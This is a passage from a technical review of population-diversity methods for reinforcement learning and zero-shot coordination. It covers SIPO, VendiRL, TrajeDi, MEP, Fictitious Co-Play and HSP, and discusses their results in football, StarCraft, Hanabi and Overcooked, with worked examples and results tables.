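Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, criticise METRA and CSF for using the same map for where a step starts and where it ends. For example, an agent might reach a door that is open half the time and locked the rest. The same actions lead to both states, so they are equivalent as destinations, but they offer very different futures as starting points. In their experiments, using one map for both reduced the mutual information between skills and outcomes.

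### SIPO: one strategy after another

Ground covered is a plausible measure of difference for a walking robot, but team games need a different measure. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) first shows how existing measures go wrong. In its example, a program has to walk from the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Two of the paths zigzag close to the diagonal on opposite sides, and a third follows the edge. Most people would say the two diagonal paths are the most alike.

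| Measure of difference | Two diagonal paths | A diagonal path and the edge path |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole paths | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Share of steps where the policies would act differently | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Wasserstein distance between the squares visited | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The first measure is at its maximum in both comparisons. The second ranks the pairs in the wrong order, because the diagonal path and the edge path require different actions only on the starting square. A more practical example is a football team in which a player at the back takes no part in the attack. Random actions by that player make two policies look different even though the team plays the same way.

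Fu and colleagues' method, SIPO (state-based intrinsic-reward policy optimization), has no strategy code. It trains a population of separate policies one after another. The first simply learns to win. Each later policy π_i has to

maximise J(π_i), subject to D(π_i, π_j) ≥ δ for every earlier policy π_j,

where J is the average task reward, D is a distance between the states that two policies visit, and δ is a minimum distance. In practice, the program adds a reward for distance from each earlier policy. The weight on that reward rises while the two policies are too close and falls once they are far enough apart, so the designer doesn't have to fix a single λ in advance.

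SIPO was tested with two versions of D. One uses a kernel function that penalises states close to those of an earlier policy and has little effect on states further away. The other uses a Wasserstein distance, which a network learns to estimate. In the football experiments, both versions took the positions and velocities of the ball and all the attackers as input.

Fu and colleagues prove that training policies in sequence achieves at least as much total task reward as training them jointly, provided that the sequence uses half the minimum distance, D is a metric, and every round of training finds the best allowed policy. Suppose that joint training would find M policies at least δ apart. If the sequence also required a distance of δ, an early policy could block two of them. With a minimum distance of δ/2, it can block at most one, since any two that it blocked would lie less than δ from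 each other. When policy i begins training, only i − 1 policies exist, so at least one of the best i from the joint solution is still allowed.

Training policies in sequence also worked better in practice. On a flat surface with five landmarks, five policies trained in sequence reached 4.5 different landmarks on average, compared with 2.2 for five policies trained together.

### Strategies found and matches won

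In StarCraft II, Fu and colleagues trained four policies for each of two battles. In the easier battle, two marines fought one zealot, an enemy that attacks only at close range, and every method won 100% of the time, including both versions of SIPO. In the harder one, two large walking machines faced 64 small enemies, and SIPO won 99% of the time with the kernel and 93% with the Wasserstein distance. Maps of the units' positions show the policies fighting in different places. The researchers measured how widely the four policies' states spread, rather than counting strategies. On the harder battle, the kernel version scored slightly higher than the best earlier method, 0.072 against 0.070, but this measure is close to the one that SIPO trains on.

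The football tests used three situations: three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, a counter-attack, and a corner kick. The counter-attack and corner kick used full teams of eleven. The table gives the number of distinct passing routes among four policies, followed by their average win rate, over three training runs. SMERL, one of the comparison methods, trains a single policy with a strategy code and a discriminator. RSPO rewards differences in actions.

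| Method | Three against one | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO with kernel | 3.0 routes, 93% | 3.3 routes, 70% | 2.7 routes, 72% |
| SIPO with Wasserstein distance | 3.0 routes, 82% | 3.0 routes, 41% | 3.0 routes, 56% |
| RSPO | 2.0 routes, 94% | 2.0 routes, 76% | 1.6 routes, 23% |
| SMERL | 1.3 routes, 91% | 1.3 routes, 45% | 1.0 route, 67% |
| Ordinary training, repeated four times | 2.7 routes, 92% | 1.7 routes, 50% | 2.0 routes, 71% |

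Repeating ordinary training competes strongly with SIPO when there are three attackers, but it finds fewer routes with full teams. Fu and colleagues also trained populations of ten policies in the three-against-one situation, where SIPO's Wasserstein version found 5.7 routes and the best earlier diversity method they tested found 3.7. SIPO found the one-two, in which a player passes to a teammate, runs past the defender and gets the ball back. None of the earlier methods found it in any run.

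The kernel version's win rate was no lower than that of ordinary training. The Wasserstein version's win rate was lower by about 10 percentage points with three attackers, 9 in the counter-attack and 15 at corners, and its later policies were often the weakest. In the counter-attack, its first policy won 48% of the time and its fourth 17%, though results varied a lot between runs. The drop in performance was larger when a simulated humanoid had to run. Ordinary training scored about 5,300, while SIPO's four policies averaged about 3,500 or 3,760, depending on the version.

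When Fu and colleagues added the players' actions to the kernel's input, the number of routes stayed at 3.0 with three attackers. With full teams, it fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in the counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 at corners. These drops are the clearest evidence against including actions when comparing behaviours.

### Far apart without a different strategy

Distance between states can mislead too. Fu and colleagues first planned to evaluate football with the same measure of spread they used for StarCraft. In the counter-attack scenario, a set of ordinary policies that always passed to the same player scored 0.0397, while four SIPO policies with different passing patterns scored only 0.0378. An extra pass between nearby players barely changes the positions on the pitch, whereas shooting from a different spot changes them a lot. They switched to a count designed for football, which lists the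 players closest to the ball in order and treats two policies as different if their lists differ.

SIPO's training reward has the same weakness. An attacker who is not involved in the move could increase the distance between behaviours by walking to another corner of the pitch, even though the attack stays the same.

METRA's temporal distance has a problem in games where players cannot undo a move. In a 20-turn card game, for example, the first player might discard either a red or a blue card, after which everyone plays in exactly the same way. The discarded card and the turn number stay visible. The map φ can then equal the turn number after a red discard and minus the turn number after a blue one. Each turn changes φ by exactly 1, which the constraint allows because no sequence of moves leads from a red game to a blue one. Both codes earn the highest possible total, 20, even though they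 differ only in the first discard, which may not matter.

In Lintunen's VendiRL, the user chooses the measure by supplying a function that gives two skills a similarity of 1 if they are identical and a lower value the more they differ. For n skills, VendiRL puts the similarities in an n × n table, divides it by n and calculates the eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The Vendi Score is e raised to the entropy of these eigenvalues, treated as probabilities. It is an effective number of skills, between 1 and n, and VendiRL uses it as the reward.

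In an example with eight skills, Lintunen measured similarity by how much the skills' paths overlapped. Untrained skills scored 2.65, and skills trained with mutual information scored 7.62. The score cannot exceed the number of skills, and it rewards greater distance only while the measured similarity keeps falling. Lintunen also combined two similarity functions to train 16 skills that differed both in direction and in how widely they moved. Both examples used a simple two-dimensional box.

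The same football policies can receive very different scores depending on which behaviour k compares. Suppose four policies all attack on the left, and each shoots from a different place. Two of them share a passing route, and the other two each have their own. If k is 1 for policies with the same route and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the score is 2.83. The score is 4 if k compares shooting positions in the same way, and 1 if it compares the side of the attack.

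## TrajeDi: differences between whole trajectories

TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, uses a varied population of policies to train one more policy for zero-shot coordination. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) consider groups that agree on a training method, train separately and then have to play together. Each group trains several different policies and a single best response to all of them, and only the best response plays with the other groups. They hope that a policy that plays well with as many good strategies as possible will also play well with another group's best response.

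### The loss

Training minimises

L = −[ Σᵢ ( J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ) + J(BR, BR) + α JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) ],

where BR is the best response, π₁ to πₙ are the members of the population, and J is the average task reward of a pair. J(πᵢ, πᵢ) requires each member to score well with a copy of itself, so the population stays competent. J(BR, πᵢ) requires the best response to score well with every member. J(BR, BR) requires it to score well with its own copy, which resembles the test, where its partner is a best response from another group.

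The last term, weighted by α, rewards the members for differing from one another. The best response gets no diversity reward, but all the policies share one loss, so a member loses reward if it becomes so unusual that the best response can no longer play with it.

### What the diversity term compares

The probability of a trajectory τ under a member is a product of two parts:

P(τ|πᵢ) = Y(τ) πᵢ(τ).

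Here πᵢ(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the member gave to its team's actions, and Y(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the environment's events, such as which card was drawn. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the logarithm of P(τ|πᵢ) divided by the population's average probability for the same trajectory. Y(τ) is a factor in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The program can therefore compute the divergence from how likely each member was to take the recorded actions, without the probabilities of the card draws.

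The ratio has a familiar meaning. If all n members are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that member i played the match:

p(i|τ) = πᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ πⱼ(τ).

The logarithm in the divergence equals log p(i|τ) + log n, which is the reward that DIAYN's discriminator approximates. TrajeDi has to evaluate every member on every match to calculate this logarithm exactly.

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) shows that the members' own entropies lower this reward. Each member can therefore increase the reward by acting more predictably, whereas DIAYN rewards each skill for acting randomly.

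Lupu and colleagues compare trajectories rather than states because a player who sees only part of the game may need their whole history to choose an action. In Hanabi, for example, the right move can depend on a hint given several turns earlier.

### The action discount

TrajeDi adds a discount γ, between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the match each comparison includes. For every time step t, the program calculates a local action kernel,

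δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = ∏ₜ′ πᵢ(aₜ′|sₜ′)^(γ^|t−t′|).

The action at step t has an exponent of 1, its neighbours have γ, and actions two steps away have γ². A small exponent moves a probability closer to 1, so distant actions affect the product less. The diversity term is then the average of

log( δᵢ,ₜ(τ) / average of the members' kernels )

over members, over the matches each member plays, and over time steps. With γ = 0, only the action at step t counts. With γ = 1, every kernel equals πᵢ(τ), and the result is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole trajectories.

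Lupu and colleagues introduced the discount for games with many nearly identical good policies. Without it, a population could maximize the objective by differing in a single irrelevant action in a long match.

Suppose two football policies play for 100 steps and differ only in which arm the goalkeeper tends to raise at the first step. Each policy raises its preferred arm 99% of the time and the other arm 1% of the time, and the choice affects nothing later. The table compares this pair with two policies that differ in the same way at every step.

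| γ | Different at the first step only | Different at all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 nats | 0.637 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.021 nats | 0.693 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.122 nats | 0.693 nats |
| 1 | 0.637 nats | 0.693 nats |

With γ = 1, raising a different arm once earns 92% as much reward as doing so for the whole match, compared with 1% when γ = 0.

The discount works less well as the policies become more certain. If each policy raised its favourite arm 99.99% of the time, the reward at γ = 0.9 would be 0.172 nats instead of 0.122. If each policy always raised its favourite arm, the reward would be the full 0.693 nats for any γ above 0, because zero to any positive power is still zero.

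With a small γ, TrajeDi also rewards differences whether or not they matter. It favours policies that differ often, and a goalkeeper who waves throughout the match differs at every step from one who doesn't. Counting different actions step by step had a similar flaw in the grid example from the previous section.

### The matrix game

Lupu and colleagues tested the method on a game with one move. Player 1 picks one of ten rows, player 2 picks one of ten columns without seeing the row, and both receive the number where they cross. Ten combinations pay 1:

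- Column 1 pays 1 with either row 1 or row 2.
- Each of columns 3 to 10 pays 1 only with the row of the same number.

Neighbouring combinations among rows and columns 3 to 10 pay 0.02, and everything else pays 0.

Self-play gives no reason to prefer any of the ten combinations, since a team that settles on any one of them, such as row 7 and column 7, gets the full reward every time. But if each team had settled on one of the ten at random and the teams then swapped partners, the mixed pairs would average a reward of about 0.12. Column 1 is the choice that generalises, because it works with two different rows.

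The loss favours column 1 for the same reason. Take a population of two, so that the loss contains five task-reward terms.

| Population | Best response | Task reward | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 with column 1; row 2 with column 1 | Row 1 with column 1 | 5 | 0.693α |
| Row 3 with column 3; row 4 with column 4 | Row 3 with column 3 | 4.02 | 0.693α |
| Row 3 with column 3, twice | Row 3 with column 3 | 5 | 0 |

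Only a population that uses column 1 can collect both rewards in full. If α is zero, such a population has no advantage over one that plays row 3 and column 3 twice.

The researchers trained 50 two-member populations with TrajeDi, 50 populations without the diversity term, and 50 individual agents. All three groups reached the maximum score in self-play, and the TrajeDi best responses reached it fastest. The TrajeDi best responses scored as well in cross-play as in self-play, so they had all learned the compatible solution. The other two groups did only slightly better than chance in cross-play and did not differ significantly from each other. In this game, therefore, training a population with a common best response is not enough without the diversity term. Zhao, Song and colleagues later reran the game in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021)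 and reported that their method learned it faster than TrajeDi.

The result depends on rows 1 and 2 giving exactly the same reward, and on no other winning combination offering such a choice. A person might well call the two rows one strategy. If the players could also raise an arm, with no effect on the reward, two members could both play row 3 and column 3, raise different arms, and collect the full diversity reward without losing any task reward. The training loss would then no longer single out column 1.

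The discount can't help in a game with one step, because there are no neighbouring actions to discount. If the players raised their arms in a separate second step, γ = 0 would restore the preference for column 1. A population that used both rows and raised different arms would then earn twice the diversity reward of one that only raised different arms, because it would differ at both steps. With γ = 1, the two populations would earn the same.

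Later researchers make the same complaint about larger games. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, 2023) give the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger once instead of learning a new way to walk. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that TrajeDi's diversity term does not use the task reward, so two cooks who do the same job by different routes count as different. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (*PopGen*, 2026) accept that the routes are different but argue that a population trained for such differences may not cover the strategies that matter to a partner.

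### Hanabi

Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25, is a much harder test. The figures below come from the conference poster by Lupu, Cui and colleagues. All the agents used Other-Play, a training method that exploits the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, it shuffles the card colours during training so that agents can't build a convention around a particular colour.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
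|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agents | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Best response to an ordinary pool | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Best response to a pool trained with TrajeDi | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 | 0.13 |

The abstract of the full paper, *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021), also reports better cross-play than both baselines but gives no numbers.

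As in the matrix game, an ordinary pool brought almost no benefit, scoring only 0.01 points higher in cross-play than individual agents. Adding TrajeDi raised the cross-play score by 0.43 points. With TrajeDi, the policy that someone would actually use scored within 0.02 points of the individual agents in self-play, a difference no larger than the stated margins.

The diversity reward may still have lowered the scores of the pool's members, which the poster does not report. The best response gets no reward for being different, so any drop in performance should be mainly in the pool. TrajeDi may have produced weaker or odder members that were still good practice partners.

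The cross-play scores measure compatibility between separate runs of the same method. They are good evidence that TrajeDi makes its best responses more consistent across runs, but they don't measure how well a best response would play with a person or an agent trained by another method, who might give the hints quite different meanings.

### Learning from sampled matches

Hanabi has too many possible trajectories to add up, so a program has to estimate the diversity term from a sample. The average is easy to estimate if each member plays its own matches. It is harder if the program reuses one member's matches to update another, or reuses old matches after the policies have changed. The program then has to weight each match by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that played it. This ratio is called an importance weight.

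For a whole trajectory, this weight is a product with one factor per action. Suppose the policy that played the match chose evenly between two actions, while the policy of interest chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight is always 1, but after 100 steps a typical match has a weight of about 2 in 10 billion, and rare matches have enormous ones. If the first policy almost never takes an action that the second often takes, the variance has no upper limit. An estimate from a few thousand matches could be far off.

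This is a general problem with importance sampling. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which trains policies to withstand disturbances, reports that weights can collapse to zero or explode and that long trajectories make the estimates worse. It reduces the problem by using shorter windows and capping some of the weights. The problem applies to TrajeDi when a program reuses matches, and Lupu and colleagues named learning from stored data as a next step. The action discount would not remove these weights, because the average is still over whole matches.

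Fresh matches need no such weights, but they can still give noisy estimates. *DyJR* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, warns that a bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence does not bound the individual terms or gradients in a sample. In the goalkeeper example with γ = 1, a match usually contributes 0.683 nats, but one time in a hundred the goalkeeper raises the other policy's favourite arm and the match contributes −3.91 nats.

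Some later population methods compare one action at a time instead. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' action probabilities in each state, which is close to TrajeDi with γ = 0. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) also uses action probabilities because a divergence between whole trajectories takes too much computation.

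### Adding varied reward shaping

In TrajeDi, every member of the population trains on the same task reward. Powell, Yu and Tokekar point out in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) that a future partner may have trained on a different reward. For example, two developers might both want their Overcooked agents to deliver soup. Because deliveries are rare early in training, developers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in the pot or picking up a dish. Different choices of these rewards can produce agents with different habits, even though the goal is the same.

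Powell and colleagues vary these extra rewards and keep TrajeDi's diversity term. They choose ten sets of weights for six features of the game and train a separate TrajeDi population and best response with each set. At test time, each of the ten best responses picks an action, and the cook takes the most common one. The test partners had trained with a standard team algorithm and randomly chosen shaping weights that none of the ten populations had used. The table gives the average reward from deliveries in three kitchens.

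| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi best response | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten voting, same shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting, shapings from a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voting, evenly spread shapings | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voting, shapings with high predicted reward | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

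The paper's headline gains of 62% to 119% are measured against ten voting best responses with the same shaping. Much of the improvement over ordinary TrajeDi comes from voting alone, which more than triples the reward in Random3. Varied shaping increases the reward further in every kitchen. All the versions built on TrajeDi kept the diversity term, so the experiment doesn't show how much that term contributed.

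Some of the gains from shaping may also come from teaching the cooks their jobs more effectively, rather than from preparing them for more kinds of partner. For the last row of the table, Powell and colleagues used a small network to predict which of 1,000 random sets of weights would lead to the most deliveries, and kept the best ten. These sets covered only 63% of the possible range, the least of the four selection methods, and gave very high rewards for filling pots and for picking up dishes and soup. They still did better than random sets, which covered 92%.

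## Maximum entropy population training: differences between action choices

TrajeDi compares whole trajectories, and its importance weights can make the estimated gradients extremely noisy. Zhao and colleagues avoid these weights in maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which compares the choices of population members one action at a time. They designed MEP to train agents to play Overcooked with people without using human data. It first trains a varied population, then trains a single final agent to play with all its members.

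### The objective

Write πᵢ for member i's action probabilities in the current state. Zhao and colleagues start from a measure they call population diversity:

PD = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ).

The first term is high when each member acts randomly, and the second is high when the members' probabilities differ. The second term needs n² comparisons, and it becomes infinite if one member sometimes takes an action that another never takes. Zhao and colleagues therefore train on a cheaper quantity, population entropy, which is the entropy of the members' average policy π̄:

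PE = H(π̄), where π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s).

This takes only n evaluations and cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

Population entropy is a lower bound on population diversity. The entropy of πᵢ plus KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ) equals −Σ πᵢ(a) log πⱼ(a), summed over actions, so averaging over all pairs gives

PD = −Σ π̄(a) · (1/n) Σⱼ log πⱼ(a).

An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so replacing the first with the second cannot increase the total. The result is −Σ π̄(a) log π̄(a), which is PE.

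Because entropy is the average of −log π̄(a|s), each member can train on the reward

R − α log π̄(a|s),

where R is the task reward. During this stage, every member plays with a copy of itself. Suppose that in some state four of five members always go left and the fifth always goes right. Going left then earns −log 0.8 = 0.223, and going right earns −log 0.2 = 1.609, both multiplied by α.

In Overcooked, a cook has six actions (four moves, waiting, and interacting with an object), so the population entropy is at most log 6, or 1.792 nats. A match lasts 400 steps and each soup is worth 20 points. With α = 0.01, the highest possible entropy adds 0.01 × 1.792 × 400 = 7.2 points per match, about a third of the points for one soup. With α = 0.04 it adds 28.7 points, so a population could gain from acting more randomly even if it then delivered one fewer soup per match.

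### What the bonus pays for

Rearranging the definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence splits the population entropy into two parts:

H(π̄) = average of the H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ).

The first part measures how random the individual members are, and the second measures how much they differ. The table gives both parts for pairs of agents choosing between two actions.

| Probabilities of the two actions | Individual entropy | Difference between members | Population entropy | Population diversity |
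|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80/20 and 20/80 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | infinite |

Under PE, two agents that each choose between two actions by coin flip receive exactly the same reward as a pair in which one agent always picks the first action and the other always picks the second. The original measure, PD, ranks the three pairs by how much their members differ, so replacing PD with PE loses this distinction.

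If random moves delay the soup, the task reward will still favour members with different but equally fast routines over members that act randomly. But when a choice hardly matters, for example while a cook waits 20 steps for the soup to finish, acting randomly barely lowers the reward. Members also don't need to settle on different routines, because each can become more random regardless of what the others do.

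DIAYN penalizes the differences in actions that MEP rewards. If every code is equally common in a state, the Jensen–Shannon divergence here is the term I(A;Z|S), which DIAYN subtracts from its objective. MEP also has no term for the states its members visit, so two members can earn a bonus just for gripping the same cup with different amounts of force.

The average policy π̄ can also be misleading in states that only one member visits. If only one cook uses a certain corner of the kitchen, π̄ there still includes the other members' action probabilities, so the bonus depends partly on how policies that have never trained in that corner would act.

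### How much entropy the populations had

Zhao and colleagues trained populations of five with several values of α and recorded the population entropy when the task reward was highest during training. The table shows their results, in nats, for five kitchens.

| α | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 | 1.120 | 0.878 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
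| 0.01 | 1.057 | 1.139 | 0.840 | 1.079 | 1.151 |
| 0.02 | 1.029 | 1.074 | 0.947 | 1.093 | 1.171 |
| 0.03 | 1.134 | 1.203 | 1.028 | 0.957 | 1.715 |
| 0.04 | 1.194 | 1.353 | 1.122 | 1.460 | 1.791 |
| 0.05 | 1.127 | 1.364 | 0.996 | 1.703 | 1.791 |

In Counter Circuit, the entropy reaches 1.791 nats, almost the maximum of 1.792. Differences between the five members can contribute at most log 5, or 1.609 nats, so at least 0.182 nats must come from randomness in the members' own action choices.

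The true share of randomness is even higher. If the average policy is exactly uniform, each action has an average probability of 1/6. Each of the five members contributes a fifth of that average, so no member can choose any action more than 5/6 of the time. Each member therefore has an entropy of at least 0.451 nats, which leaves at most 1.341 nats for the differences between members. The total would be the same if all five members acted completely at random, and the table does not show how close they came to that.

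For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used populations trained with a lower α, 0.04 in Forced Coordination and 0.01 in the other layouts. At these values, the bonus raised the entropy by 0.490 nats in Forced Coordination and by 0.163 in Counter Circuit. It made little difference in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and in Coordination Ring the entropy was slightly lower than without the bonus. The entropy often rises or falls by about 0.1 nats between neighbouring values of α, so the smaller changes may be noise.

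Zhao and colleagues describe populations trained with the bonus as more varied in behaviour and more random, and videos show both. Without the bonus, all five pairs follow much the same routine, in which one cook passes the onions and then a plate, and the other fills the pot and delivers the soup. With the bonus, one cook passes two plates in a row or leaves an onion in a random spot.

### Practising with the hardest partners

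The final agent practises with three saved versions of each member, from early, middle and late in training, which makes 15 partners. If the program picked partners evenly, the agent could raise its average score by concentrating on the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners from 1 (easiest) to 15 (hardest) by the agent's current score with them, and pick each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. The hardest partner comes up 23% of the time, compared with 7% under even sampling, and the five hardest together account for 79% of matches.

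In the extreme case where the program always picks the hardest partner, training maximises the agent's worst score across the population's members. Zhao and colleagues extend this to human partners. If a person's probability for every action is always within a factor of 1 ± ε of some member's, the agent's expected score with that person is at least (1 − ε)^T times that worst score, where T is the number of steps. This guarantee is very weak over a whole match. With T = 400 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is only 1.8% of the worst score.

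A partner can also be hard to play with because it is incompetent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used the same kind of sampling and reports this problem in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. Playing with unskilled partners produced almost no reward, so the program picked them more often, which left the agent with even less reward to learn from.

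### Results with a human proxy and with people

Zhao and colleagues first tested the final agents with a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Over five training runs in each of the five kitchens, MEP always scored higher than self-play, TrajeDi and three other population methods, one of which trained on PD directly. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for hard partners lowered MEP's score.

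People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then played with the agents. Averaged over the five kitchens, MEP again scored highest, and people paired with it did about as well as two people playing together. The scores for self-play and one older population method came from an earlier study with the same procedure, so those comparisons are less direct. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the MEP agent was more flexible in Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a loop. The self-play agent delivered soup in only one direction, while the MEP agent went either way depending on where the person stood.

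Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PECAN*, trained their own MEP agent with the recommended settings and found it less flexible. In Asymmetric Advantages, it took soup from the same pot 88.9% of the time, although its partner used both. Zhao and colleagues had given using one pot and ignoring the other as an example of what goes wrong with self-play. In Cramped Room, when a person deliberately blocked the agent's way to the onions on the right, it stood still until the person moved, although there were also onions on the left. These are individual cases from a paper that proposes a competing method, but they show that training with an MEP population doesn't reliably produce an agent that adapts.

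### Fictitious Co-Play: variety without a diversity reward

Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), get a varied population without a diversity reward. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains 32 agents separately in self-play from different random seeds. They save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then trains as a best response to all 96 saved copies, whose policies stay fixed.

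The seeds are meant to produce different conventions, such as which cook gives way, and the saved versions, or checkpoints, provide different levels of skill. In one experiment, Strouse and colleagues removed the earlier checkpoints and varied the size and memory of the partners' networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Training partners | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
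|---|---|---|---|
| All three checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Agents that practised only with fully trained partners made less than half as many deliveries with the human proxy as agents that also practised with clumsy and half-trained ones, even though both groups had partners from all 32 seeds. Differences between separately trained experts were therefore not enough. This makes the randomness that MEP's bonus rewards look less like a defect, because a partner that sometimes wanders off or puts an onion in the wrong place may prepare an agent well for a person who does the same.

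In a study with 114 people, Strouse and colleagues found that FCP delivered more soups than self-play, a population that trained together, or an agent trained with an imitation of human play. Participants also preferred FCP to all three.

Zhao and colleagues report that MEP with five members outperforms FCP with ten. This suggests that MEP needs fewer members, but it doesn't show which method is better at full size, because they also found that FCP improves with more members, and the original FCP used 32. They also gave every population method early checkpoints, the most important part of FCP, so MEP's scores include that benefit.

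*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* offers a closer comparison. It trained eight agents for each method, saved two earlier checkpoints of each agent, and trained a single best response to each population. It used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. A third population had 24 agents whose varied preferences came from extra rewards for particular kitchen events. The test partners were 12 new agents with varied preferences.

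| Training population | Final agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Single best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| MEP | Single best response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Varied preferences | Single best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |
| FCP | Adapts to partner | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| MEP | Adapts to partner | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| Varied preferences | Adapts to partner | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |

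For single best responses, the differences between FCP and MEP are small compared with the stated errors, so the entropy bonus had no clear effect when both populations included early checkpoints. The population with varied preferences did better, especially in Ring, but it came from 24 separately trained agents instead of eight, and its members resembled the test partners.

### Partners with chosen preferences

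Varied preferences give the designer more control over how partners differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced such a method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). HSP assumes that people care about things besides the score and models each of these biases as an extra reward function during self-play. An extra reward for handling plates, for example, could produce a partner that keeps picking up plates. HSP then trains an adaptive agent with the resulting population. In the paper's Overcooked experiments, HSP agents helped people more than the baselines did.

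With these rewards, unlike with an entropy bonus, designers specify in advance which differences count. However, they have to list suitable events for each game, and training enough partners takes a lot of computation.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) tests FCP, MEP, TrajeDi, HSP and two other methods on a common benchmark, with self-play as the baseline. The benchmark covers six Overcooked kitchens and a football task in which the agent joins three teammates, and it includes tests with people in Overcooked. The latent-strategies paper cites *ZSC-Eval* for the claim that well-chosen preferences produce behaviour closer to that of human teams than other ways of building a population do, and gives this as its reason for including a population with varied preferences in training.

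### Whether Overcooked tests conventions

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added states that an unknown partner might cause to an agent's training. From the results, they concluded that most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked come from unfamiliar states rather than incompatible conventions. They therefore consider the original game unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

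This would explain why untrained checkpoints help FCP so much. Bad partners leave objects in odd places and stand in the way, so the agent learns what to do in many more situations. Individual randomness in an MEP population would have a similar effect. If so, good scores in Overcooked are evidence that an agent can cope with unusual situations, but little evidence of whether its practice partners had different strategies.

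Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which practising in every state is not enough. Some of its tasks require partners to work out a shared protocol while they play. An agent needs to adapt to its partner's convention in these tasks, and it can't learn to do so by practising with random partners because they have no convention.

### One policy for every partner

Even a population with truly different strategies may not produce an adaptive agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either passes, for zero points, or guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. He then sees the number.

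Four numbers can be matched to four signals in 24 ways. If Bob treats all 24 as equally likely and never learns from earlier rounds, a guess is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point on average, so he should always pass. If he remembers which number went with each signal, he can soon guess correctly. Always passing is much easier to learn than keeping track of a partner's signals.

Ni and colleagues used MEP to train a population of Alices, then trained a single Bob as a best response to them. With a small population, Bob did about as well as a method that infers Alice's intentions and selects a matching specialist. With a larger population, he did worse than that method and settled on a fixed compromise. In a difficult Overcooked kitchen, they used varied rewards instead of MEP to train the population and increased it from 5 to 75 members. The single best response improved with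 more partners, but the method that selects specialists improved more.

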